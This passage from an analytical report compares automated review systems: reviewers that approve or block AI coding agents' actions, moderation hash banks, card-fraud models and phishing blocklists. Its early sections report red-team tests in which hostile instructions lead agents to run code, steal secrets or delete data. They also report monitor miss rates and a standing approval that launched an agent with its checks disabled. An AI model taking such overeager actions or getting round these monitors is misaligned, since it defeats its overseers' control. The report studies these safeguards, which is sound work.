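The March error rates are for an older reviewer. The default model is now Claude Sonnet 5, according to Anthropic, and in most sessions the reviewer scores an action's severity instead of writing an explanation. That may shorten the wait, but there is no comparable table of error rates for the newer design.

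The best evidence of improvement comes from Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and gave Anthropic some of those that got past auto mode. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information about its environment, such as whether a code repository was public. On a second set of attacks, which Anthropic had not seen, the revised reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Anthropic reported in August that the false-negative rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so neither rate estimates how often auto mode fails in ordinary use.

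Anthropic has widened the reviewer's use. On 14 August 2026, it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps on those plans. Current versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses a fixed boundary instead of the list of tools that auto mode uses. The agent works in a *sandbox*, a restricted area where it can edit certain folders and run local commands but can't reach the internet by default. A second agent, Auto-review, judges only requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and illustrates it with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use.

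Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review judged the other 720 and denied seven. Codex then found a safer way to continue in four cases, and stopped and asked the user in the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone all 720 times, so the snapshot implies 240 times fewer interruptions, in line with the roughly 200 that Trębacz and colleagues report. They label the snapshot illustrative and note that the proportions depend on the work and the settings.

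This is a cascade whose first stage is the sandbox boundary rather than a model. The boundary check takes almost no time, and persuasion can't change its verdict. Its false negatives are harmful actions inside the sandbox, such as damaging the user's own files, which never reach Auto-review. The boundary also limits what a mistaken approval can do. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning that it changes who answers a request but not the sandbox's limits.

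Auto-review's published error rates are hard to compare with Anthropic's because the two companies count different actions. On a sample of requests that users had approved, Auto-review approved 99.1%. The remaining 0.9% is about twice auto mode's false-positive rate, but Auto-review's denials made up only 0.07% of everything the agent did. Some of the denials may also have been correct, since a user's approval is weak evidence that a request was harmless. Trębacz and colleagues list tired reviewers among the reasons for building the system.

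On synthetic tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions. When hostile instructions prompted the agent to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data, Auto-review caught 99.3% of the actions. Including destructive deletions and tampering lowered the second figure to 90.2%, mainly because Auto-review rated the missed cases as not serious enough, and the researchers often agreed. On a harder benchmark, it rejected at least one action in 96.1% of harmful runs, though the rejection could come after the harmful step. None of these tests used real overeager actions, so they don't show that Auto-review would do better than auto mode on Anthropic's 52 real ones.

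One outside test included both products. Anthropic commissioned the evaluator Trajectory Labs to run 72 scenarios, ten times each, in which a web page or file contained hostile instructions. Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But attacks on Claude models with no reviewer succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. That left auto mode almost nothing to stop, so the test provides little evidence of how well auto mode works. For the OpenAI model, the rate without a reviewer was 19.03%, so Auto-review stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would have worked. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review before the results appeared.

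Some OpenAI staff had also granted broad standing approvals. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of their coworkers let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. One had permanently approved a command that started a second copy of Codex with its checks switched off. Codex also lets users approve a type of action for the rest of a session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. Unlike a rule in a settings file, such an approval expires on its own.

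### Meta's RADAR

Meta has automated part of a slower kind of review, in which a colleague normally reads each change to a shared body of code before it goes live. Engineers and AI agents both propose changes. AI has greatly increased the number and size of these changes, and the share reviewed within 24 hours has been falling. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, which approves the safer changes and leaves the rest to people. The latency budget here is hours, and the scarce resource is the reviewers' attention.

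A change written by an AI agent has to pass three checks. Fixed rules first exclude sensitive code and changes from sources Meta hasn't vetted. A statistical model then estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident, and only changes below a set level of risk go on. Finally, a language model reads the code and must classify every edit as a safe type, such as the removal of unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. A change that fails any check goes to a person.

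Unlike auto mode, RADAR approves a change only if it passes every stage, so each added stage produces more false positives. Meta can tolerate these because a false positive only sends the change to a person, who would have read it anyway. RADAR also delays approved changes from automated sources before they go live, so that a person can still reject them.

RADAR grants standing approvals, but with more conditions than a Claude Code allow rule. If a program always makes the same mechanical change, such as renaming a function everywhere, Meta reviews the program once and then accepts its output without a language model reading each change. Meta approves a set of instructions for AI agents only after a 60-day record with no incidents and few reversals, and caps the number of changes made with it each day. The cap limits the damage from a wrong approval, whereas a Claude Code settings file that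 allows "python" does not.

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them into use. Engineers reversed these changes a third as often as other changes, and the changes caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate. Selection could plausibly explain these differences, though chance could not with this many changes. RADAR is meant to pick out changes that are unlikely to cause incidents, so its changes should have a low incident rate even if its review caught nothing.

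The risk model's accuracy suggests how large this effect could be. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the model flags the riskiest 10% of changes, which include 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% include the remaining 40%, so even before review their incident rate is about one thirteenth of the flagged group's, or (0.4 / 0.9) / (0.6 / 0.1). RADAR's usual limits are much stricter, admitting only the safest half, fifth or twentieth of changes depending on their source, and its fixed rules exclude more. Selection could therefore account for most of the fiftyfold difference. It would also explain why reversals, which the risk model isn't mainly designed to predict, differ only threefold.

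The published rates may also make RADAR look better than it is because their denominator is all the changes it reviewed, including about 200,000 that it didn't put into use itself. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that nobody assigned changes to RADAR at random. They also report that Meta relaxed the risk limit from the safest quarter of changes to the safest half, and conclude that safety held steady, but they give only overall incident rates, not separate rates for before and after. The changes between the old and new limits are the most informative because they are the riskiest that RADAR now accepts, and their incidents would be hard to see in an average over half a million changes.

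RADAR may not account for all of the time savings either, because simple changes would presumably have moved faster under human review too. The median time in review was 35% shorter for RADAR than for human reviewers. Adams and colleagues also report that the median time from proposal to completion fell by "over 330%". A duration can't fall by more than 100%, so they may mean that changes reviewed by people took three or four times as long.

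Meta could settle both questions by having human reviewers check a random share of the changes that RADAR approves, then comparing incidents and delays with those for approved changes that skip human review. Incidents are rare among these changes, so the experiment would need a large sample, but RADAR does 25,000 reviews a day and would supply enough changes fairly quickly.

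## Content moderation under time pressure and its banks of past decisions

Meta also reuses verdicts when it moderates images and videos on Facebook and Instagram. Once reviewers decide that an image breaks the rules, they can add it to a *Media Matching Service bank*, and software then looks for copies. *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a ruling by the Oversight Board, the outside body that hears appeals against Meta's moderation, describes these banks. Each bank is a verdict cache keyed by *fingerprints* (or hashes), short strings of data that software computes from the images. Depending on the bank, Meta deletes matching copies or covers them with a warning screen. Some banks instead hold images judged harmless, which the software leaves alone.

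Unlike the caches in coding agents, a bank can also be used to search material that is already online, so an entry added today can lead to the removal of a post from last year.

### Exact and perceptual fingerprints

An exact fingerprint matches only identical files. Two different images almost never share one, but a trivial edit, such as cropping a picture or saving it in another format, changes the fingerprint completely and prevents a match.

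A perceptual fingerprint depends on what the picture looks like. A simple version shrinks the image to a small grid of grey squares and records which square is brighter in each of 64 neighbouring pairs. Two images match if their fingerprints differ in at most a chosen number of these pairs. According to the Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), an American civil liberties group, such fingerprints survive slight changes such as a watermark, but text laid over the picture will probably prevent a match.

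A wider tolerance catches more edited copies but also more unrelated images. If the fingerprints of unrelated images were random, two of them would differ in ten places or fewer about once in 100 million comparisons. However, the software compares each upload with every entry in the bank. The technology industry's shared database of terrorist material held 320,000 different images and videos when the Center wrote, and with a bank that size, about one innocent upload in 300 would match an entry. A tolerance of five places would reduce this to about one in 7 million but miss more edited copies. Deployed systems generally use longer fingerprints, which make chance matches much rarer. But real images aren't random, and those with the same layout, such as screenshots, tend to have similar fingerprints.

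Faulty software can cause many more errors than chance. The Center notes that Meta reported restoring more than 413,000 items in early 2022 that a bug in its matching technology had wrongly flagged.

Even a perfect match can lead to a wrong verdict, because the fingerprint leaves out the caption, the account and the reason for posting. One account may post a photograph of a massacre as propaganda, and another may post it as evidence of a war crime. The Center considers matching well suited to images of child sexual abuse, which are illegal in almost any context. It wants a person to check each match when context matters.

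### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a comment containing a cartoon of the national police crest. It showed three officers beating a figure on the ground, with a motto that Meta translated as "Baton and Kick". Sixteen months later, when Facebook had recorded three views of the comment and no complaints, Meta's software matched the cartoon to an entry in a bank of content linked to criminal organisations and removed the comment.

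The cartoon broke no rule, and Meta later said that a reviewer had put it in the bank by mistake. The user appealed, but Meta upheld the removal under a different policy, against inciting violence. Of 215 users who appealed against the removal of the same image, 210 won. But a successful appeal corrected the verdict on only that post and left the stored verdict in place, so the bank could go on removing other copies.

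Meta had a system for noticing such mistakes, and the removals and successful appeals triggered an alert to its engineers at around the time the comment came down. But when the Board took up the case a month later, nobody had reviewed the entry. Meta only then took the cartoon out of the bank, restored the remaining posts and cancelled the penalties on the users' accounts.

The 98% is the success rate among people who appealed. Meta calculated the total number of removals but barred the Board from publishing it, so outsiders can't tell how many users the mistake affected or what share of them appealed.

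Far fewer appeals would have been enough to identify the bad entry. Suppose reviewers grant 10% of appeals against a correct entry and judge each appeal independently. The chance that at least four of the first five succeed is about 1 in 2,200. At the success rate in the Colombian case, the chance is 99.6%. A rule that suspended an entry when at least four of its first five appeals succeeded would almost certainly have caught this mistake and would rarely have suspended a correct entry.

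The Board made three recommendations:

- Meta should reassess any entry that attracts many appeals, if a high proportion of them succeed.
- It should limit the time between identifying an entry for review and removing it from the bank, and publish data to the Board on whether it meets the limit.
- It should publish the rate of mistaken entries for each policy.

Meta accepted the first recommendation in part. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that suspends an entry after a small number of successful appeals, provided they make up a reasonable share of the total, until someone reviews it again. Meta expected more of the teams that run banks to adopt it. On the second recommendation, Meta said that some established banks pick out entries with many appeals within 48 hours, but that each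 bank would keep its own standards. It declined to publish error rates for the banks, arguing that they would give an incomplete picture because another part of the system may correct a bank's mistake. This is a fair point about how to interpret the figures, but without them nobody outside Meta can tell whether the circuit breaker has reduced the number of bad entries.

### Footage that people share to condemn it

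More recent disputes often concern posts that show something terrible to draw attention to it. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* covers two Instagram videos of graphic events in Iran, which users had posted to raise awareness. Meta removed both, then reversed its decisions after the Board selected the cases. In another 2026 decision, about videos of sexual harassment on public transport in India and Brazil, the Board told Meta to widen its exceptions for posts that raise awareness. The Board's summaries don't attribute these removals to image banks, but a bank is prone to the same mistake, because the footage has the same fingerprint whether the person posting it approves of the events or objects to them.

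The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed 62 experts for a 2026 report on the moderation of terrorist content. Those who worked for platforms said that a person usually checks what machine-learning models flag, but that matches with known terrorist material are removed automatically. Some interviewees worried that automatic removal also takes down journalism and research. Their accounts make the risk credible but don't show how often it happens.

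### One hour to remove terrorist content

Since 2022, an EU regulation has given companies that host users' content one hour to remove terrorist material after an authority orders them to. Euronews (2024) lists the 2019 livestreamed attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, among the events that prompted the law.

The company has an hour to carry out the order. The regulation doesn't expect it to judge the content first, and a company that disagrees generally has to remove the post and object afterwards. The accuracy of the verdict therefore depends mainly on the authority, which has no such deadline. *Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online* (2026), commissioned by WODC, the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, found that most of the delay comes before the order, during legal assessment and checks with the police. Dutch officials estimate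 that about three quarters of the content they flag never leads to an order, because it falls in a grey area or has already disappeared.

Germany has published some of the few counts of contested removals. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Transparency Report as per Article 8 of the Terrorist Content Online Regulation* (2026) gives these figures for 2025:

| Reason for removal | Requests | Items removed | Objections or complaints | Successful |
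|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour order from the police | 245 | 243 | 6 | 6 |
| Measures by companies exposed to terrorist content | – | 10,562 | 42 | 7 |
| Voluntary request from the police | 29,792 | 27,772 | not reported | not reported |

The police withdrew all six orders that anyone objected to, which were 2.4% of the total. The true error rate could be higher, since a company has little reason to spend money defending one user's post. It could also be lower if some of the six had only formal defects.

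The figures for the companies' own measures are even harder to interpret. The seven reinstated items make up 0.07% of removals but 17% of complaints. If the removals that nobody complained about were wrong as often as those that drew complaints, there would be about 1,760 mistakes. People with a good case are presumably more likely to complain, so the real number is probably lower, but the possible range is very wide.

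In the Netherlands, companies complied with almost all of about 330 orders in 2024 and 2025 within the hour. WODC found no sign that they systematically removed lawful content, but nobody had appealed against a Dutch order, so no court had checked the authority's judgement.

Most warnings about the rule concern incentives. One company told FRA that it always removes first and reviews later, and an interviewee from another said that fines encourage small companies to be "better safe than sorry". A company that receives two orders in a year may have to adopt further measures against terrorist content, which gives it a reason to remove doubtful posts before any order arrives. These predictions are plausible but can't be tested by counting orders, because the counts don't include lawful posts that companies remove under their own rules.

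Authorities sometimes send several orders at once, each with the same deadline, so a small company can miss the deadline even if it reviews each order quickly. Some officials told FRA that they would accept compliance within 24 hours, which suggests that the one-hour limit is tighter than much of the material requires.

### Germany's 24-hour rule

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which took full effect in January 2018 and has since been replaced by EU law, required platforms to judge for themselves whether content was unlawful. They had to delete "obviously unlawful content" within 24 hours (Heldt, 2019, *Reading between the lines and the numbers*). Critics predicted that platforms would delete lawful posts to avoid fines.

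The first reports showed platforms rejecting many user complaints. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, Twitter found that only about 11% of the content users reported required action. The Counter Extremism Project (2019), which campaigns for stricter rules, says that Google and Twitter together rejected almost four fifths of complaints.

These rejection rates don't measure wrongful removal, which also depends on how many complaints had merit. If 5% of reported posts were unlawful and a platform removed 11%, more than half of its removals would be wrong even if it caught every unlawful post. Companies could also remove posts under their own terms instead of the law, and the Project argues that they did so to escape liability. So the statistics neither confirm nor rule out the critics' prediction.

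In the Project's study of videos by the terrorist group ISIS on YouTube, 24% stayed online for more than two hours, and people had uploaded 91% of them more than once. A bank of fingerprints should catch repeat uploads, so the study suggests that YouTube was slow to add some videos to its bank, or that the copies differed too much to match.

### Live video and the Christchurch attack

A bank of past decisions has no match for an event that is happening for the first time. The Christchurch gunman streamed the attack on Facebook for 17 minutes. Facebook said the first user report arrived 29 minutes after the stream began, 12 minutes after it ended. Even an instant response to that report would have prevented none of the live viewing, and a one-hour limit is longer than the whole broadcast.

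Fingerprints helped Facebook block copies of the attack video. The company said it removed about 1.5 million videos of the attack in the first 24 hours, and blocked more than 1.2 million of them during upload. Up to a fifth of the copies it found had therefore got past the upload check, and the total excludes any it never found. People had re-edited and re-recorded the footage, and Facebook counted more than 800 visually distinct versions. Each version too different to match needed a new entry, so the bank always lagged somewhat behind new versions.

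Phone calls pose the same problem as live video. DoorDash, an American food delivery company, analyses calls between customers and couriers as they happen. The listener hears an abusive sentence before the software can classify it, so the company can only end the call and prevent further contact.

### SafeChat

DoorDash's SafeChat system reviews each written message before delivery and can hold it back. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025) describes two versions of the system. In the original cascade, a free moderation service cleared about 90% of messages. A fast language model examined the rest and left about 0.2% of all messages for a slower, more precise model. After several months, DoorDash used about 10 million examples to train its own small model to replace the first two stages.

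The small model usually answers in under 300 milliseconds and handles 99.8% of messages alone. It escalates the rest to a slower model, and these can take up to three seconds. Users therefore hardly notice the review of an ordinary message such as "I'm outside", but a threat has to go through the slower model.

In a 2026 conference talk, also called *SafeChat*, Pereira said that the small model sends "less than 10%" of messages to the language model, and that a low single-digit percentage of messages are unsafe. With 4 million messages a day, a 0.2% escalation rate means 8,000 language-model reviews, while 10% means 400,000. The lower rate is hard to reconcile with good recall. If 1% of messages, or 40,000 a day, are unsafe, a second stage that sees only 8,000 messages can catch at most a fifth of them. The small model may handle some swearing by itself, or the two figures may describe different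 versions of the system. QCon AI's *After It Works*, the summary of a talk about DoorDash's newer moderation platform, says about 90% of content never reaches the expensive stage, so an escalation rate near 10% seems more typical of the current design.

Errors in the first stage can go unnoticed. At DoorDash, the small model cleared abusive messages that used abbreviations, so they never reached the language model, which might have interpreted them correctly. The company learned of these cases from complaints that reached its safety staff, then retrained the small model on more abbreviations.

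Incidents of verbal abuse fell by roughly half after SafeChat's launch, but this before-and-after comparison had no control group, so other changes may have contributed. DoorDash hasn't published either error rate.

Two features of the design limit the harm from mistakes. The language model scores severity on several scales, so DoorDash can mask a swear word, block an insult, or let someone who receives a threat cancel the order. A false positive at the lowest level masks only one word. If the company's own model goes down, messages go to an outside moderation service, which is slower but saves DoorDash from having to allow or block everything.

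### How carefully people review

A cascade often relies on people at the last stage or to label training data, and they also become less careful under load. Pereira regards about 1,000 examples as the practical limit for a test set that people are asked to check, because beyond that "people would just answer with anything". This is an engineer's observation, not a controlled study, but it agrees with the decline among Anthropic's testers as they worked through more permission requests.

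Adding reviewers helps less if they misunderstand the rule in the same way. Meta told the Oversight Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters the type of bank that held the Colombian cartoon. If the company followed that procedure, both reviewers made the same mistake. The Board's *Knin cartoon* (2022) describes a case in which about 40 moderators left up a post that portrayed ethnic Serbs as rats. If each had an independent 20% chance of recognising the violation, the chance that all 40 would have missed it would have been about 1 in 7,500. According to the Board, moderators thought the hate speech policy covered only explicit comparisons.

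More time would probably not have corrected that misreading, though it might help a moderator notice a caption or look up an unfamiliar crest. After the Colombian case, the Board suggested that Meta consider giving reviewers more time, staff and training. Neither ruling includes the time moderators spent on each post, so we can't tell from them how accuracy changes with speed. A platform could measure this by giving the same posts to moderators with randomly assigned time limits and comparing their verdicts with those of specialists who have no limit.

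### Using appeals to correct a cache

Content moderation has an advantage over most AI review because the same stored verdict affects many people who can object. In the first half of 2025, according to FRA, online platforms reported more than 10 billion moderation measures to the EU's public database, over half of them fully automated. If even 0.1% of the automated measures were wrong, platforms made at least 5 million mistakes. But the same volume lets a platform find a bad entry quickly, as it could have done from the first few of the 215 Colombian appeals.

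A verdict cache in one developer's coding agent may reuse a wrong refusal only two or three times, which is too few for a statistical rule. The operator could pool objections from many users, if the cache key is general enough for their cases to match, or could remove the entry and run a new review after a single objection. The new review would take a few seconds, whereas the cartoon stayed in the bank for a month or more after Meta's alert.

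As in any verdict cache, complaints lead platforms to correct wrong refusals but not wrong approvals. Platforms can partly compensate by letting other users report what they see, but usually nobody else sees a shell command.

Harm is also easier to undo in content moderation. Meta restored the Colombian comment about a month after removing it, although a political cartoon may matter less once a protest has ended. A platform that suspends a disputed entry risks leaving up some harmful posts, but it can still remove them later. If a coding agent's cache suspends a disputed refusal and allows the command, a shared branch could be permanently lost.

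## Payment fraud and phishing

A bank reviews a card payment while the customer waits at the till, so the latency budget is a few seconds. Mistakes are usually easier to undo than restoring a deleted code branch, because the bank can usually refund the money. Phishing sites, which imitate a bank or a shop to steal passwords, also leave little time for review, since many disappear within minutes.

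### How a card payment is authorised

When a customer taps a card, the shop's terminal sends the details to the shop's bank. That bank forwards them through a network such as Visa to the *issuer*, the bank that gave the customer the card. The issuer checks that the account is open and has enough money, scores the payment for fraud, and sends back an approval or a decline. The shop waits for the answer, so the fraud check is a blocking review.

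Visa (2024) gives issuers 10 seconds to answer a shop payment, or 5 seconds in Europe. In the United States, issuers must also average no more than 5 seconds per answer over each calendar month. Outside Europe, a shop must wait at least 15 seconds before giving up, which leaves time for Visa to step in if the issuer is late.

Companies that issue cards through a payment processor have a few seconds to make their own decision. Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations* allows them 2 seconds. Increase's *Real-time decisions* allows 4 seconds for a payment and 2 for confirming the cardholder's identity, and the company has to fetch the details, decide and reply within that time.

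A company can ask the cardholder to confirm a suspicious payment. In a feature that Stripe is testing, the company declines the payment and has Stripe text the cardholder. A genuine customer can then confirm and try again. This second check can take a minute because the first attempt has already ended within its deadline. For online purchases, Stripe's *Issuing real-time authentications* describes a similar check before the payment, in which the company can approve the cardholder, refuse, or ask for more proof, for example on every purchase above a certain amount.

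### When the issuer doesn't answer

If the issuer misses Visa's deadline, Visa approves or declines the payment on its behalf using Stand-In Processing. According to Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing*, this takes milliseconds and follows rules that each issuer sets in advance. This lightweight fallback lets Visa cover missed deadlines without approving every affected payment or declining them all.

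Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025) has a similar arrangement and makes the issuer liable for every payment that Stand-In approves. An issuer can't avoid this risk by telling Stand-In to decline everything, because the issuer's spending limits must be at least as high as Mastercard's defaults. This gives issuers a strong reason to answer on time. Mastercard can also fine issuers that perform badly. For cash machines and Maestro debit cards, it counts an issuer as substandard if, for two months in a row, more than 2% of transactions fail because the issuer was unavailable, faulty or late.

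Stripe lets customers choose whether late decisions become approvals or declines, and some can have Stripe apply a set of fallback rules instead. Checkout.com's *Relay authorization requests* specifies an automatic decline. If an approval arrives after the shop has given up, Visa requires the shop to send a message reversing it, because otherwise the issuer would have approved a payment that the shop believes never happened.

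### What a fast model can use

Messages and other checks take up most of the time allowed, so the fraud model has to return a result in a fraction of a second. Many companies use gradient-boosted trees, which add up the results of many small decision trees. In *SR-Fraud*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) trained such a model on data from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, using more than 100 facts about each payment. These included running summaries of the customer's earlier payments, which a system can prepare in advance. The model returned a result in less than 0.1 seconds.

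Other developers report similar speeds for their own systems. *LLM-Enhanced Self-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Step E-Commerce Payment Fraud Risk Detection* (2025) reports a latency under 50 milliseconds in production. A language model helped design that system's training, but a much smaller model makes the decisions. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), a system for detecting money laundering, had a latency budget of 200 milliseconds. Its 99th-percentile latency was between 3.6 and 8.0 milliseconds in repeated runs on one machine. It saved time by writing explanations only for the 98 of 2,000 tested payments that raised an alert.

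A faster model does not help when the delay is in the data it receives. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) measured this problem in computer security, where some log entries arrive hours late because a laptop was offline. With realistic delays and 2% of entries lost, the recall of one detection method fell from 62% to 58%, and its median detection delay rose from 2.7 to 5.3 seconds. Simple rules that look for known signs of attack kept their recall.

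There is much less evidence about language models in this role. Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, examined 18 sources on fraud and investigation, and none gave a clear figure for time or cost per decision. Four of 14 sources on content moderation had some evidence on speed, cost or efficiency, though Gabani's search for those sources had focused more specifically on deployed systems.

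### A language model as the second stage

Tan and colleagues, whose study appeared after Gabani's search, measure both delay and detection. They propose a cascade in which tree-based models and fixed rules screen all payments and a language model examines the doubtful ones. The language model reads up to 15 of the customer's recent payments and gives a risk score from 1 to 5. Rules learned from earlier mistakes then adjust some borderline scores.

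They tested this second stage on 16,140 payments from nine weeks, 813 of them fraudulent. For a fair comparison, they had each system block 982 payments. The table gives each system's difference, in percentage points, from a set of decision trees trained only once.

| System | Precision | Recall, all fraud | Recall, fraud burst in week 8 | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees retrained monthly | +3.8 | +4.6 | +10.2 | under 0.1 seconds |
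| Language model with learned rules | +6.8 | +8.2 | +34.5 | 1.3 seconds |

The language model's overall advantage over the retrained trees was not statistically significant. It did much better on the burst, a coordinated attack that produced 206 frauds in one week, catching 24 percentage points more of them, or about 50 frauds. Over the whole nine weeks it caught only about 30 more, so it must have caught about 20 fewer of the other 607. The retrained trees were at least as good on familiar fraud, while the language model was better at detecting a new pattern. The data include only one large burst, so it is hard to know how often the language model would have this advantage.

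The language model performed well only with the customer's history. Tan and colleagues found that it blocked 4.5% of payments when given the right customer's history, 1.9% when given no history, and 60.6% when given a different customer's history. A cache that returned the wrong customer's records would therefore be worse than providing no history.

Speed would limit where a company could use this design. About one decision in ten would miss Stripe's 2-second deadline, not counting any delay in sending the answer. Most would fit within Increase's 4 seconds. A version that wrote out its reasoning took a median of 47.3 seconds, far over even Visa's 10-second limit. A smaller model that Tan and colleagues trained and ran themselves took a median of 0.74 seconds and detected fraud about as well as the full system. Tan and colleagues' system fails open if a reply is unreadable, so that a faulty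 model can't suddenly block many customers.

All the payments in the test had already passed Coinbase's existing checks, and the researchers kept every fraudulent payment but only a sample of the legitimate ones. The precision figures therefore don't apply to ordinary traffic. The test also didn't measure the complete cascade, because the language model scored every payment instead of only those the first stage flagged as doubtful.

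### A few hundred alerts a day

Fraud teams also review payments after they have gone through. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) describes a system in which a slower model raises alerts and investigators block the card if they confirm the fraud. This can take from a few minutes to several days. The block comes too late to stop the first payment, but it can prevent later ones. Payments made with the card in the meantime give the investigators more evidence.

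The number of investigators limits how many alerts are useful. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) therefore has the model raise a small, fixed number of alerts each day. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, 1,000 of them fraudulent, and its staff can check 500. Even if every alert were correct, they would find only half the fraud. If 40% were correct, they would find a fifth. The bank would also have to set the cut-off so that at most 0.05% of payments raise an alert.

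More alerts can make the people checking them less careful. *FAA Framework* (2025) lists alert fatigue among the main problems card fraud investigators face, and uses a language model to gather and document evidence for them. The language model's work can take minutes without delaying a customer.

A cascade can also reduce the number of alerts that people review. In a two-day test, the security system in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* started with about 422,500 events a day. Fast detectors picked out 4,732 signals, and the system combined related ones and sent 85 alerts a day to a language model. Another 21 severe signals went straight to the analysts. In total, the analysts received 42 to 47 alerts a day, of which two or three were false. The fast detectors took 11 microseconds per event, while the two language models tested took 0.9 and 6.1 seconds per alert. At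 about one call per 5,000 events, even the slower model cost $0.76 a day.

### Labels that arrive weeks later

Investigators check some payments and can label those within days. For most other payments, the bank learns of fraud only when a customer disputes the charge. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied how to adapt to changing fraud under these conditions in a 2015 paper on delayed labels. Later work has kept the distinction between labels from investigators and those from customer disputes.

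The 2018 study of streaming strategies trains one model on investigators' recent findings and another on the older, delayed labels. It then combines their scores:

score = *w* × (recent model) + (1 − *w*) × (delayed model),

where *w* is between 0 and 1. If a new kind of fraud scores 0.8 on the recent model and 0.1 on the delayed one, giving them equal weight produces 0.45. A single model trained on all the labels might hardly notice the new pattern. In the example above, investigators add 500 labels a day, while about a million older payments become old enough for the bank to treat as settled.

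Tan and colleagues allowed two weeks for labels to arrive, so a model making decisions in week 8 could train only on payments from week 6 or earlier. Neither the trees nor the learned rules had any examples of the burst. The language model detected it by comparing each payment with the customer's recent behaviour. Retraining more often would not have helped until the labels arrived.

A bank never learns whether some payments were fraudulent. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that some customers rarely check their statements, so a bank may record fraudulent payments from their accounts as legitimate. When the bank blocks a payment, it also can't observe whether the customer would have disputed it. Tan and colleagues had to estimate the fraud rate among blocked payments from slightly less suspicious ones that went through. When they repeated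 the test with the true outcomes, recall was 2.7 points higher, with slightly more payments blocked. A bank could get better evidence by allowing a small random share of the low-value payments it would normally block, though this would let some fraud through.

These delays are easy to leave out of an experiment. *Minimizing the Societal Cost of Credit Card Fraud* (2019) calls late verification a major drawback for models that learn from labels and notes that researchers rarely impose the operating limits that real fraud teams face. A test that gives a model yesterday's true labels will overestimate how quickly the model can respond to new fraud.

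### Phishing blocklists as verdict caches

Browsers warn people about phishing sites by checking each address against a *blocklist* of known harmful ones. A blocklist is a verdict cache that stores refusals, keyed by a fingerprint of the address. If a fraudulent page moves to a new address, the old entry no longer matches and someone has to detect the page again.

Until 2024, Chrome's standard protection kept a copy of Google's list of unsafe sites on the user's device and refreshed it every 30 to 60 minutes. According to Google (2024), most unsafe sites by then existed for less than 10 minutes, so many appeared and disappeared between updates. The refresh interval was at least three times the lifetime of a typical unsafe site, far too long by the earlier formula for stale verdicts. The list was also growing too large for some devices.

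Google moved the check to a list on its own server, which can include a site as soon as Google discovers it. Chrome first looks in two small caches on the device to avoid unnecessary delay. If it finds no answer there, it sends part of a hash of the web address through a separate company's server, so that Google can't link the check to the user's IP address. If several requests in a row fail, Chrome temporarily goes back to the local list, so the user still gets verdicts, though older ones.

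At the time, Google was also preparing to let pages load while the check ran. This is a reasonable compromise for phishing, because typing a password takes several seconds and a warning can usually appear before the user finishes. It is riskier for a page that can do harm as soon as it opens.

9to5Google reported that Google expected the change to block 25% more phishing attempts, which is a forecast rather than a measured result. Google's *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome* reports that the system checks more than 10 billion addresses and files a day and shows over 3 million warnings. Warnings appear for about 0.03% of checks, so at this volume the caches must answer ordinary requests quickly without hiding the rare harmful ones.

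### How much harm comes before listing

Suppose 1,000 people visit a phishing site, evenly spread over its lifetime. Browsers with a local list refresh it every 30 minutes, but not all at the same time. The table shows how many people visit without a warning.

| Site's lifetime | Time until Google lists it | No warning, local list | No warning, real-time check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3 minutes | 918 | 300 |
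| 10 minutes | 12 minutes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 21 hours | 3 minutes | 14 | 2 |
| 21 hours | 5 hours | 250 | 238 |

In the first case, 300 people visit before Google lists the site, and no kind of list can protect them. The real-time check protects the other 700. A local list protects only the 82 of those 700 whose browsers refresh it in time.

The real-time check helps much less with the other sites. If a site lasts 21 hours and Google needs five hours to find it, almost all the unprotected visits happen before Google lists it. If a site is gone before Google lists it, faster updates don't help. Google's forecast of 25% is far below the improvement in the first row, which suggests that many blocked visits are to longer-lived sites, or that many short-lived sites disappear before Google finds them.

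### Measured lifetimes and delays

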